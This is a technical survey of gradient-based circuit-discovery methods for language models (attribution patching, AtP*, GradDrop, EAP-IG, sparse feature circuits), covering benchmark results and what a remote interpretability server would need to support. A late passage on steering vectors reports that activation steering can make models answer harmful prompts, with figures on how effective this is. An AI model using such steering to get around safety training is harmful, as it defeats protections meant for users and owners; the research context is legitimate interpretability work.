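Syed and colleagues compared EAP with Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC), which Conmy and colleagues had published earlier in 2023. ACDC works backwards from the model's output, patches one edge at a time, and removes the edge if the metric hardly changes.

The comparison used three tasks for which other researchers had found a circuit by hand. Two used GPT-2 small. These were the indirect object task and a "greater-than" task, where the model has to complete a date range with a later year. In the third, the docstring task, a four-layer model without MLP layers had to predict the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. For a range of cut-offs, Syed and colleagues measured how many edges of the known circuit each method recovered and how many other edges it wrongly included. EAP did best on both GPT-2 tasks, but ACDC with KL divergence did better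 on the docstring task.

On the indirect object task, the scores separated edges in the known circuit from other edges fairly clearly. Their standard deviation was 0.14 inside the circuit and 0.008 outside it, and only six edges outside the circuit scored above 0.25 or below −0.25.

The scores did much less well as estimates of the true effects. Syed and colleagues actually patched each edge of the small docstring model and plotted the results against EAP's estimates. The correlation was weak, with an R² of 0.27, and the best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, so the true effects were on average about half as large as the estimates. For the worst outliers, they moved the edge gradually from its clean value to its corrupted one. The metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so extrapolating from the initial slope overestimated the full effect. The outliers in their appendix were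 all edges from the token and position vectors. A mixture of two such vectors is an input the model never receives in normal use, which is consistent with the poor estimates Nanda had found near the start of GPT-2 small.

Such poor estimates can still beat a method based on exact patching because EAP only has to rank the important edges above the others. Scores that are too large by a similar factor leave that ranking unchanged. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the hand-made circuits used in the test contain mistakes, and that nobody can run the test on a task that researchers don't yet understand.

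*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) tests whether a circuit is faithful, meaning that the model still behaves the same way when only the circuit's edges keep their original values. Circuits that overlapped heavily with a known circuit were not always highly faithful. On many tasks, EAP's circuits were less faithful than those from a version that averages gradients over several points, and circuits from exact patching were sometimes more faithful than either.

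Syed and colleagues also combined the two methods on the docstring task, first using EAP to discard most of the edges and then running ACDC on those that remained. This recovered the known circuit better than EAP alone, and they recommend the combination. To support it remotely, the server must also let the user change the input of one component, or of one head's query, while the others read the original stream, because overwriting a component's output would change what all later components read.

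### How stable the circuits are

By 2026, researchers were asking whether a circuit describes a task or only the prompts and settings that produced it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* examines this on six tasks and five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, it scores components using the version of EAP with averaged gradients and selects the top 10%. The task's circuit consists of the components selected for at least half of the examples. The study keeps only the components and does not test individual edges.

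| Components | Median share of an example's circuit that is in the task's circuit | Extra accuracy lost from removing the task's own circuit rather than another task's |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and whole MLP layers | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

Circuits made of attention heads and MLP layers were nearly the same across examples of a task, but also across tasks. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers. Removing one task's circuit hurt performance on the other tasks about as much as on its own. The neuron circuits were specific to their tasks but varied greatly between examples. One exception was the indirect object task, where removing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.

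The result also depends on the scoring method. The study repeated the analysis with RelP, which changes the rules of the backward pass. For the same task, the circuits from the two methods shared only 23% of the components that appeared in either one. The gradient-averaging method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. An outsider would find it hard to notice either problem through an interface that offered only one kind of backward pass, or only whole heads and layers.

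*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that the circuit can also change with the kind of corruption, and that a circuit found with one sentence template may not carry over to paraphrases. The paper proposes dropping the corrupted prompt and looking instead for patterns that the gradients of several paraphrases have in common. On twelve tasks in two small models, this method did about as well as EAP and its variants, or better. However, it uses gradients with respect to the weights rather than the activations. For each example, the server would have to compute a gradient with nearly as many numbers as the attention and MLP layers have weights, and either send it to the client or carry out the rest of the analysis itself.

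## March 2024: recomputed attention and repeated backward passes

The most serious errors in attribution patching are the important components it misses. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found two causes of these misses. A head may attend so completely to one token that the slope of its attention weights is almost zero, or a component's effects through different routes may nearly cancel. AtP\*, which they published in March 2024, recomputes the attention weights to deal with flat slopes and repeats the backward pass once per layer to deal with cancellation. A remote user mostly needs the right hook sites to apply the attention correction, but needs control over the backward pass to repeat it.

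### When attention is nearly all on one token

Suppose a head can attend to only two tokens. Its weight on the first token depends only on the gap between their scores:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

On the clean prompt the gap is 8, so the weight is 0.9997. Patching in the query from the corrupted prompt reduces the gap to 0, and the weight falls to 0.5. Attribution patching instead multiplies the change of −8 by the slope on the clean prompt, which is about 0.000335. It predicts a fall of 0.0027, about 186 times too small. The query therefore gets a score close to zero, even if the whole behaviour depends on where this head attends.

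In the other direction, from a gap of 0 to a gap of 8, the slope is 0.25, so the estimated rise is 2. This is four times the actual rise, and it is impossible because the weight can't exceed 1.

Attention in such a flat region is called saturated. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small attention weight α becomes large only once its score has changed by about log(1/α). The second token in the example starts with a weight of 0.000335, so its score must change by about 8. A much smaller change would do almost nothing, as the slope indicates, but a swap between two prompts can change the score by the full amount.

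This seems to happen in real models. When Kramár and colleagues compared the true and estimated rankings of components in Pythia 12B, many of the badly underrated ones were queries and keys whose patches greatly changed an attention weight.

### The query and key corrections

The correction calculates the change in the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for what happens after them. For a query, the researcher combines the query from the corrupted run with the keys from the clean run, applies the softmax, and subtracts the clean weights. The score is then

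sum over tokens j of (new weight on j − clean weight on j) × gradient at that weight

If the metric in the two-token example has a gradient of 3 at the first weight and 0 at the second, the corrected score is −1.5, compared with −0.008 for the ordinary score. Computing the corrected score for every query takes about as much compute as the model's own attention calculation.

Keys are harder because every later token can attend to the same key. Replacing one key changes one attention score for each of those tokens, and the softmax then adjusts all of their attention weights. With T tokens, recomputing these weights separately for each key takes on the order of T³ operations per head, or about a billion for a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

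Kramár and colleagues reduce this to T², or about a million, by using a property of the softmax. When only one score changes, the other weights keep their proportions to one another. It is therefore enough to calculate the patched key's new weight. If its clean weight is p, then

new weight = sigmoid(log(p / (1 − p)) + change in score)

where sigmoid(x) is 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). For each token that attends to the key, the contribution to the key's score is

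(new weight − p) / (1 − p) × (g − b)

Here g is the gradient at the patched key's weight, and b is the average of the gradients at all of that token's weights, weighted by the clean attention. Since b is the same whichever key is patched, the program calculates it once per token.

For example, suppose a token's attention weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their gradients are 2, 1 and 0. A patch to the first key lowers its weight to 0.2, and the other two weights grow by a factor of 1.6, to 0.48 and 0.32. Multiplying each change by its gradient and adding the results gives −0.6 + 0.18 + 0 = −0.42. With b = 1.3, the shorter formula also gives (−0.3 / 0.5) × (2 − 1.3) = −0.42.

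Dividing by 1 − p is risky when p is close to 1, which is where the correction matters most. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in large models, 0.9997 rounds to 1, so the divisor becomes zero. The published algorithm avoids this by starting from the attention scores and using logarithms. An interface should therefore return the scores, or the queries and keys that produce them, rather than rounded weights.

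The two corrections together take less compute than two forward passes and need no extra backward pass. Everything after the softmax is still approximated linearly, and Zhang and Wang later found that most of attribution patching's error arises downstream of the patched component.

MLP neurons can saturate too, but reading them after their non-linear function avoids the problem. Zhang and Wang found that adding a second-order term to the estimate removed 56–67% of the error for neurons read before the function but only 2–7% for neurons read after it, which suggests that the metric was already close to linear there.

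### What the corrections need from an interface

To recompute attention, a client needs:

- the queries and keys from both runs, as they enter the dot product
- the scaling factor and the mask
- the gradients at the attention weights from the clean run

Many models change the queries and keys before comparing them. The *Pythia* (2023) models use rotary embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position in the prompt. Vectors read from a hook site before the rotation would have the wrong dot products unless the client knew the rotation and applied it.

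*Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) gives the usual scaling factor as one divided by the square root of the number of entries in the query vector. If a client left out this factor for a head with 64-entry queries, its scores would be eight times too large. The mask sets the scores for later tokens to minus infinity, so their weights become zero.

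The gradients have to be taken at the attention weights, after the softmax. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* proves that the gradient at a score, before the softmax, can be close to zero even when the gradient at the corresponding weight is large. But there is a weight for every pair of tokens, and much current attention software saves memory by never storing them all.

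A client can get these gradients another way. Before the output matrix, a head's output at token i is the weighted sum of the value vectors:

output at i = sum over j of (weight of i on j) × (value at j)

Raising one weight slightly moves the output in the direction of that token's value vector. By the chain rule,

gradient at the weight of i on j = (gradient at the output of i) · (value at j)

*FlashAttention* (2022), which introduced a way to compute attention without storing the full matrix of weights, derives this identity for the backward pass. It also shows that the attention-weighted average of these gradients equals the dot product of the output and its gradient. This average is the b in the key correction, so the client doesn't need the matrix to compute b either.

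A client that scores values and head outputs already receives the clean values, the head outputs and the gradients at those outputs, so the query and key corrections require no additional gradients. For a 1,024-token prompt and a head with 64-number values, the values and output gradients together contain about 131,000 numbers. The gradients at the attention weights would contain about 525,000, even without the masked ones. For prompts shorter than 255 tokens, the weight gradients contain fewer numbers, but the client would usually request the values and output gradients anyway.

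The query correction becomes simpler still when written this way. Multiplying each change in weight by its gradient and adding up gives

(gradient at the head's output) · (new output − clean output)

where the new output comes from the corrupted query with the clean keys and values. A server could run its usual attention software once more with those inputs and take a dot product for each query, without ever forming the matrix.

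The client can do all of this without the model's weights, because all the vectors belong to the same head. When several query heads share a key, the correction has to include all of those heads. If an interface returned only a total for the group's outputs, the client could not calculate the correction.

### When effects cancel

A component can affect the metric directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, through later layers that read its output. Suppose a patch raises the metric by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through a later layer, so the true effect is 1. If attribution patching estimates the direct part correctly but puts the indirect part at −9.99, an error of 11%, its total is 0.01, a hundredth of the true effect.

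To find such components, Kramár and colleagues propose GradDrop. It runs one backward pass per layer. Each pass sets the gradient to zero at the point where one layer adds its output to the residual stream, so no gradient flows back through that layer. The resulting estimates leave out every route through it. For a model with L layers, the final score is

(1 / (L − 1)) × sum over layers of |estimate with that layer dropped|

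The divisor is L − 1 because dropping the component's own layer always gives zero. Suppose the component in the example is in layer 1 of a four-layer model and the opposing response comes from layer 3:

| Layer dropped | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.01 |

The score is 10.02 / 3, or 3.34. This is too high, but it puts the component on the list for a real patch, which will measure the true effect of 1. In a 32-layer model with the same routes, many more passes would return 0.01, so the score would be 0.33, still 33 times the ordinary estimate.

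GradDrop rarely makes a component's score much smaller, because dropping a layer that plays no part in the component's effect leaves the estimate unchanged. If five later layers matter in a 32-layer model, the score on one prompt pair is at least 84% of the ordinary attribution patching score.

Kramár and colleagues checked whether cancellation explained the misses that GradDrop corrected. For three of the most underestimated neurons in Pythia 12B, they divided the direct effect by the total effect and got ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The two high ratios fit the explanation well. The neuron with a ratio of 0 had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between routes through later layers.

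### Why one returned gradient isn't enough

Each later layer doubles the number of routes from a component to the output, because a route can either pass through the layer or skip it. With ten later layers, there are 1,024 routes. An ordinary backward pass computes one gradient for the component, summed over all of them. If a client calculates an estimate of 0.01 from that gradient, the estimate can't be used to determine whether there was a single weak route or effects of 10 and −9.99 that nearly cancel.

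Returning the residual stream's gradients as well would help only a little. The gradient just before a layer is the gradient just after it plus the part that flowed back through the layer. A client with both gradients could use the one after the layer to estimate how dropping that layer from the backward pass would affect the gradient at the output of the layer immediately before. To do the same for earlier components, the client would have to carry that gradient back through the layers in between, which requires the model's weights.

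The server therefore has to run the extra passes. PyTorch frees the graph recorded during the forward pass after one backward pass unless the program asks to keep it, so GradDrop needs the graph to be retained. It also needs to set a gradient to zero partway through a backward pass. The server must specify what it counts as a layer. In Pythia, the attention and MLP parts of a layer read the same input and run in parallel, whereas in GPT-2 the MLP reads the attention output. Dropping a whole GPT-2 layer means setting the gradient to zero at both outputs.

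A server that lets users overwrite activations but not gradients could still support GradDrop. Dropping a layer's gradient is equivalent to patching in the layer's own clean output, as Kramár and colleagues point out. The patch blocks the gradient in the same way as overwriting a normalization divisor with its own saved value. This method would need a new forward pass for each layer, raising the compute by about half, but the server would not have to keep one graph for all the backward passes.

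GradDrop takes L backward passes, one for each layer of the model. Kramár and colleagues say that reusing intermediate results can reduce this to the equivalent of (L + 1)/2 passes. Dropping a layer doesn't change the gradients between the output and that layer, so the server can run one full backward pass, save the gradient after each layer, and restart from each saved gradient with that layer dropped. The restarted passes cover about half the model on average. For Pythia 2.8B, which has 32 layers, this reduces the total from 32 backward passes to the equivalent of 16.5, or from the compute of about 64 forward passes to about 33.

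Thirty-two passes also produce 32 sets of gradients. The server can't average these before sending them, because the formula takes absolute values first. The server could instead calculate the scores and return one number per component. When GradDrop is combined with the query and key corrections, the changes in attention weights are the same in every pass, so the server only has to calculate them once.

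### The tests on Pythia

Kramár and colleagues tested these methods on Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 12 billion parameters. They scored attention components and MLP neurons separately, at each token position. The attention components were each head's query, key, value and output before the output matrix. The metric was the negative log-probability of the clean prompt's next token.

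| Prompts | What changes | Components |
|---|---|---|
| One indirect object pair | The name of the person giving a drink, and so the recipient | Attention |
| One city pair | Barcelona becomes Beijing before "Country:" | Neurons |
| One random pair | Two unrelated passages of text | Both |
| 120 indirect object pairs | Combinations of six names | Attention |
| 100 article pairs | An object that takes "a" becomes one that takes "an" | Neurons |

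The comparison measured how many forward passes each method needed to find and confirm the components with the largest true effects. The count includes the passes used to make the estimates and those used to patch components one at a time in the estimated order. Confirming the top 100 takes 100 passes if the order is perfect, but 5,000 if even one of those components is 5,000th in the estimated order.

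The alternatives to attribution patching did not use gradients. One patched components individually in a random order. Two others patched components in groups, then searched the groups with the largest effects. One of these searched the groups once, while the other split them repeatedly. A fourth method patched random sets of components and estimated each component's effect from the results.

Ordinary attribution patching clearly beat all of these, and AtP\* improved on it further. For attention components on the city pair in Pythia 12B, most of the improvement came from the query and key corrections. For neurons, GradDrop greatly improved the rankings of the worst misses. Because a few misses remained, finding every important component took much more compute than finding 90% of them.

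The two passages in the random pair don't differ in a carefully controlled way. Attribution patching and AtP\* did only somewhat worse on this pair, which is tentative evidence that they don't depend on carefully controlled prompt pairs.

GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompt pairs. Cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt, so a component that the method misses on one pair often gets a high score on another. The extra backward passes also add a fixed cost for every pair, even when they find nothing new. The advice in the paper reflects this:

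| Components | One prompt pair | Many prompt pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Attention components | AtP\* | Attribution patching with query and key corrections |
| Neurons | AtP\* | Ordinary attribution patching |
| Whole layers | Activation patching, or patching in groups if that takes too many passes | Activation patching, or random sets if that takes too many passes |

An owner could therefore support most work on large sets of prompts without offering retained graphs or edited gradients. Kramár and colleagues also leave GradDrop out of the version they recommend for edges, where it would multiply an already large amount of computation.

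The study evaluated the rankings of estimated effects, but not how close the estimates were to the true effects. It did not count false positives, since real patches would remove them. It covered only one family of models and a few kinds of prompt, because finding the true effects required patching every component.

### Checking for missed components

AtP\* can still miss components with large effects, so Kramár and colleagues add a statistical check. The researcher sets aside the highest-scoring components, such as the top 1,024, and tests the rest. Each forward pass patches a random set of the remaining components at once and records the change in the metric. The researcher then estimates each component's effect by subtracting the average change across sets without it from the average across sets with it, so every pass provides some evidence about every remaining component.

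The check then uses Welch's t-test, a standard way of comparing two averages, to find a limit that the effects of the remaining components are unlikely to exceed. For example, it might find with 99% confidence that no missed component changes the metric by more than 0.1. More passes generally lower the limit. In one test on a single prompt pair, the limit levelled off fairly early at the size of the largest effect that had actually been missed. In another test, on many prompt pairs with no large missed effect, the limit kept falling, and the whole check took much less computation than patching 1,024 components on every pair.

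The estimates assume that the effects of patching several components roughly add up. When they don't, each estimate is biased by the component's total interaction with all the others times the probability of including a component in a set. Small sets keep this bias low. The researchers tried probabilities of 1% and 3% after finding that higher ones gave worse estimates.

Pythia 410M has about 688,000 neuron positions on a seven-token prompt, so even at 1%, each pass would overwrite roughly 6,900 of them, scattered across all layers and tokens. An interface that allowed only one patch per request could not support this. But the check needs no gradients, and each pass returns a single number. If the server kept the corrupted activations in memory, the client could send a random seed, the probability and a list of components to leave out, and the server could choose the sets itself.

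## 2024 to 2025: gradients on altered forward passes

The methods so far take gradients from runs on ordinary text. Two methods published in March 2024 also change the forward pass. Integrated gradients runs the model on mixtures of the clean and corrupted prompts, which no text could produce. Sparse feature circuits rewrite activations as learned features, and the original version adds extra networks inside the model to do this. Both methods can require the server to write an activation into the model, run forward from it, and then run backward through the result.

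### Averaging the gradient along a path

Suppose an activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The metric equals the activation up to 1 and stays at 1 above that. Patching in the corrupted value lowers the metric from 1 to 0, but the metric's slope at 3 is zero, so edge attribution patching (EAP) predicts no change.

In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Michael Hanna and colleagues address this with integrated gradients, an older technique for working out which parts of an input influenced a network's output. Their method, EAP-IG, keeps the EAP formula but averages the gradient over m runs:

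score(A → B) = (change in A's output) · (1/m) × sum over k from 1 to m of (gradient at B's input in run k)

input to run k = corrupted embeddings + (k/m) × (clean embeddings − corrupted embeddings)

The embeddings are the token vectors at the start of the residual stream. The last run uses the clean prompt itself, so with m = 1 the method is the same as EAP.

If the activation in the example moves in proportion to the embeddings, five runs give it the values 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The slope is 1 at the first value and 0 at the others, for an average of 0.2. Multiplying by the change of −3 gives −0.6, which is much closer to the true effect of −1. Fifty runs would give −0.96. Two runs would give 0, because the slope is 0 at both of their values, 1.5 and 3.

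Real models also seem to need more than two runs. Hanna and colleagues tried between 2 and 50 runs on three tasks in GPT-2 small. With two, the circuit for the greater-than task was unfaithful, but with three or more the results were similar. They chose five to be safe. With five runs, the server does six forward passes and five backward passes for each prompt pair, which takes about four times as much compute as EAP.

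EAP-IG also works with KL divergence, for which plain EAP gives every edge a score of zero. The mixed inputs produce outputs that differ from those of the clean prompt, so their gradients are usually not zero. An owner who supported EAP-IG could therefore offer one metric for all tasks if the server kept the clean output probabilities for comparison.

### Moving everything or one layer at a time

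EAP-IG changes every activation at once, so its score can differ from the effect of patching a single activation. Suppose the metric is a × b, and both activations are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching a alone lowers the metric by 1. EAP estimates this correctly because the slope for a on the clean run is 1. In EAP-IG, b falls along with a, so the slope for a falls from 1 to 0. Over many runs the slope averages 0.5, which gives a score of −0.5 instead of −1.

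This may help explain why EAP-IG's scores are not clearly better estimates than EAP's. In the GPT-2 small tests, its errors were not consistently smaller. Its scores correlated above 0.8 with the true effects on every task, always higher than EAP's, but its ranking of all the edges agreed less well with the true ranking. EAP-IG generally did better only among the top 50 or so edges.

EAP-IG's circuits were still usually better than EAP's. On a task that asks for the country of a given capital city, they recovered at least 20 percentage points more of the model's behaviour at every size. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP scored the edge from the token vectors to the first MLP layer too low. On the indirect object task, both methods levelled off at about 60%, while circuits based on exact patching soon passed 80%.

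*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses a version that leaves the prompt unchanged and sets a component's output inside the model to a series of values between its clean and corrupted ones. In the a × b example, b would stay at 1, and the score for a would be correct. Components that feed into one another need separate runs, but heads in the same layer can share one, so the number of runs grows with the model's depth rather than its total number of components. GPT-2 small has 24 attention and MLP layers, plus the token vectors, so using five steps for each takes about 125 backward passes.

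| Gradients averaged over | What the server writes | Backward passes in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run only (EAP) | Nothing | 1 |
| Clean and corrupted runs | Nothing | 2 |
| Five mixed inputs (EAP-IG) | Token embeddings | 5 |
| Five mixed outputs, one layer at a time | Outputs of every attention and MLP layer | About 125 |

Hanna and colleagues found that the layer-by-layer version performed about as well as EAP-IG on their six tasks. They also tested a third version, from the AutoCircuit library, which moves all component outputs at once. It did worse than EAP-IG on every task except indirect object identification.

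The simplest alternative to EAP-IG averages the gradients from the clean and corrupted runs, and EAP-IG beat it only on subject–verb agreement. This is the most useful result for a remote service, because a server that accepts only text could provide most of EAP-IG's benefit with one extra backward pass.

For EAP-IG itself, the user could send two prompts and a number of steps, and the server could interpolate between their embeddings without revealing them. The server could also average the gradients before returning them, because the formula multiplies them all by the same activation change. Averaging would keep the response no larger than for ordinary attribution patching. The layer-by-layer version needs much broader access, because the server has to write values at every hook site and record the operations that follow.

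### A path that depends on the model

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *EAP-GP* that some of the runs along a straight path are wasted. For one edge in the indirect object task, they found that the gradient was close to zero in the first and last fifths of the path, so points there contribute almost nothing to the average.

Their method, EAP-GP, lets the model's gradients choose the path. It starts at the clean activation and measures the squared distance between the model's current output and its output with the corrupted activation. Each step moves in the direction that reduces this distance fastest:

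next point = current point − gradient of the distance / length of that gradient

The method then averages the metric's gradient over these points, as EAP-IG does. Every step in this formula has length 1, so the last point may not be the corrupted activation.

In tests on six datasets and three sizes of GPT-2, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, EAP-GP improved circuit faithfulness by up to 17.7% on individual datasets.

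EAP-GP is harder to offer remotely than EAP-IG. A server can process all of EAP-IG's mixed inputs in parallel, but each point in EAP-GP depends on the gradient at the previous one. Each point also needs two gradients: one of the distance, to choose the next step, and one of the metric, for the score. A client that computed the path itself would have to exchange full activation vectors with the server at every step, so running the whole loop on the server would make more sense.

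### Learned features and the remaining error

Researchers often can't tell what a single neuron or head represents, because it responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites an activation as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Marks and colleagues asked people to rate how interpretable features and neurons were from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen features averaged 52.8 and randomly chosen neurons 32.6. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety rather than a random sample of people.

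The autoencoder has an encoder, which calculates how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds one vector per feature. Together they split an activation x into

x = sum over features of (feature's activity × its decoder vector) + constant + error

The error is the part of x that the features don't reproduce. In this study it accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations. Because the sum includes the error, rewriting x doesn't change the model's output.

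The gradients follow from the chain rule. If g is the gradient of the metric at x, then

- gradient for a feature = g · (its decoder vector)
- gradient for the error = g

Suppose g is (2, −1) and a feature has the decoder vector (0.6, 0.8). The feature's gradient is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. If its activity rises from 0 to 5 between the prompts, its score is 2. If the error also changes by (0, 0.5), the error's score is −0.5. The activation as a whole changes by (3, 4.5), so its score is 6 − 4.5 = 1.5, which equals the sum of the other two scores.

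A client with its own autoencoder can therefore score features using only x from both runs and g from one of them. It doesn't need the model's weights or have to send the server anything about the autoencoder. This also works with integrated gradients, because moving all the features and the error at one site along a straight line also moves x along a straight line. The server only has to write the intermediate values of x into the forward pass and return the gradients.

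Marks and colleagues mention this approach, but they made the autoencoder part of the forward pass and let PyTorch calculate the gradients. The error is x minus the autoencoder's reconstruction, so raising a feature raises the reconstruction and lowers the error by the same amount. These changes cancel, which would give every feature a gradient of zero, so the researchers blocked the gradient through the error. That also removed part of the gradient for earlier layers, so they copied the gradient from just after the autoencoder to the point just before it. For the scores of individual features, this method gives the same result as the client's dot product.

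### When the autoencoder has to run on the server

To score the connection from an early feature to a later one, the researcher needs both g and a measure of how the later feature responds to the earlier activation. A client could get this measure by sending the later feature's encoder weights as the starting vector for a backward pass from the later site. Each later feature of interest needs its own backward pass, so the server would have to retain the graph or repeat the forward pass.

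Researchers sometimes want an early feature's score to include only the effects that travel through later features, not through later error terms. An ordinary gradient adds the two together. To separate them, the server has to run the later autoencoders inside the model and block the gradients through their errors.

Testing a circuit also requires running autoencoders during the model's forward pass. Marks and colleagues set everything outside the circuit to its average value and let the rest of the model recompute. A change in one layer alters the features in the next, so each encoder must run on the altered activations. The server would have to load the user's autoencoders, or pause at every site and wait for the client to send a new activation.

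These autoencoders can be large. The study used 19 of them with Pythia-70M, a six-layer model with 70 million parameters. Each autoencoder has 64 times as many features as the activation has entries. Together they contain about 640 million weights, nine times as many as the model.

Training the autoencoders takes a lot of data but no gradients from the model. Each was trained on activations for about 2 billion tokens. At 512 numbers per token and two bytes per number, that is about 2 terabytes per autoencoder and about 38 terabytes for all 19. A model's owner could avoid sending this much data by training them on its own servers or publishing autoencoders for the model.

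The features made circuits smaller. On subject–verb agreement, fewer than 100 features and error terms explained most of the model's behaviour, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. But removing the residual stream's error terms severely damaged the model's performance, so an interface that returned only feature scores would omit important effects. Attribution patching was generally accurate for features, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients improved those estimates considerably.

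### How the variants rank

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compare these methods on a common benchmark. The circuit tests cover indirect object identification, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. For each method, they build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and plot how much of the model's behaviour each circuit recovers. The score is the area between this curve and perfect recovery, so lower is better. The final column below is a simple average over the 11 task-model combinations for which all the main methods have results.

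| Method | Indirect object task, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Indirect object task, Llama-3.1 8B | Harder science questions, Llama-3.1 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.075 |
| EAP-IG, mixed inputs | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.068 |
| EAP-IG, mixed activations | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.095 |
| Component scores | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| Component scores with integrated gradients | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
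| Random scores | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with mixed inputs performs best on average, but its lead over plain EAP is small and comes mainly from the indirect object task in Qwen. Without that result, plain EAP would lead slightly on average, at 0.068 compared with 0.073 (lower is better). The version of EAP-IG that interpolates activations inside the model needs many more passes. It did well on most tasks but poorly on the science questions in Llama, and it did best on a small model trained to contain a known circuit.

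The component scores did much worse, probably because the benchmark counts all of a component's outgoing edges when it adds that component to a circuit. These are the scores that a client can calculate without the model's weights, and they gained more from integrated gradients than the edge scores did.

Exact patching was not always best either. It scored 0.02 on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen. It was so slow that the researchers used fewer examples, which may account for some of the difference. It also measures edges one at a time, so it doesn't show what happens when many change together.

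A separate part of the benchmark tests whether a method can find where a model represents a particular concept. Sparse autoencoder features did no better on this test than the plain entries of the activation vector. On the easier science questions in Gemma 2 2B, for example, swapping selected features between prompts changed the answer as predicted in an average of 70% of cases across layers, compared with 82% for swapping selected vector entries. An owner would therefore gain little by offering autoencoders for this purpose.

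Teams later competed on the benchmark. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), combining several methods worked particularly well for finding circuits, as did filtering out components whose contributions were unstable.

### How much the circuits vary

A method that scores well on a benchmark can still give a different circuit when it is run on another sample of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this on three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They made 100 new datasets from each original one by sampling its examples with replacement, and ran EAP-IG on each. On average, two of the resulting circuits shared 56% of their combined edges. Rewording the prompts caused less variation, with an average overlap of 80%.

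Some of this variation comes from the model itself, and gradient methods add more noise. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across examples was typically about half the mean. For EAP's estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

On the indirect object task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, Méloux and colleagues compared a six-edge circuit from EAP-IG with a nine-edge circuit from the average of the clean and corrupted gradients. The circuits shared only one edge, and both were poor, each giving a different answer from the full model on 69% of the examples. So although the average needs less computation and did nearly as well as EAP-IG in GPT-2 small, it may not pick out the same edges.

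*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) presents CEAP, a modified method that substantially reduces the variation between samples. But it attributes the changes caused by rewording to the model itself, which tends to use different circuits for different sentence templates, so a better estimate of the gradient would not remove those changes.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap across at least 100 resampled datasets is above 80%. A client that has saved the scores for each prompt pair can do this resampling on its own computer without more backward passes, because one pair's scores don't depend on the other pairs in the dataset. For 1,000 pairs and all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, the scores take up about 130 megabytes. If the interface returned only averages, the check would require many more backward passes.

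### Tracing a steering vector

Researchers who can write activations can study steering vectors, which they add to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour, for example to make it refuse a harmless request or comply with a harmful one. In the 2026 paper *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha used EAP-IG to find which connections carry a steering vector's effect on refusal in three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

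The researchers run the same text with and without the steering vector, so they don't need matched prompts. They add the vector at ten strengths, from a tenth of its full size to full size, and average the gradients in the later layers. The metric is the logit of the steered model's top token minus the logit of the unsteered model's top token, applied at every position in a response where the two tokens differ. The server would need to write to the residual stream at only one layer, but at every token, and backpropagate from metrics at many positions.

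Between 8% and 11% of the edges were enough to recover 85% of the steering effect. Almost none of the strongest edges led to queries or keys, which suggested that steering depends little on where the heads attend. The researchers checked this by generating text with steering while forcing every head to use its attention weights from an unsteered run. Steering became only 8.8% less effective on average, compared with 64% when they did the same with the values. A remote version of this check would have to save and overwrite attention weights in every layer for each new token.

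The researchers also used the average gradient at the steering layer to find which entries of the vector mattered. In Llama 3.2 3B, setting all but 9 of one vector's 3,072 entries to zero reduced its success at getting the model to answer harmful requests by only about 5% in one test. Such access carries a risk for model owners. Gemma 2 2B gave unsafe answers to 80 of 100 harmful prompts with a steering vector, and to none without steering.

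## 2025 to 2026: altered backward rules, second derivatives and exact checks

Integrated gradients averages the slope over several runs to improve on the estimate from a single poor slope. From 2025, researchers also tried to improve the estimate from a single run by changing the rules of the backward pass, and in 2026 Zhang and Wang added the second derivative. Guided-AP, a method from October 2026, leaves the gradient unchanged and measures a few components exactly to find out how wrong the other estimates are. These methods place very different demands on a server.

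### RelP: replacing the tangent

In *RelP*, Jafari and colleagues keep the attribution patching formula but replace some derivatives in the backward pass with rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that divides a network's output among its inputs. Most of these rules hold one part of an operation constant so that the rest is linear.

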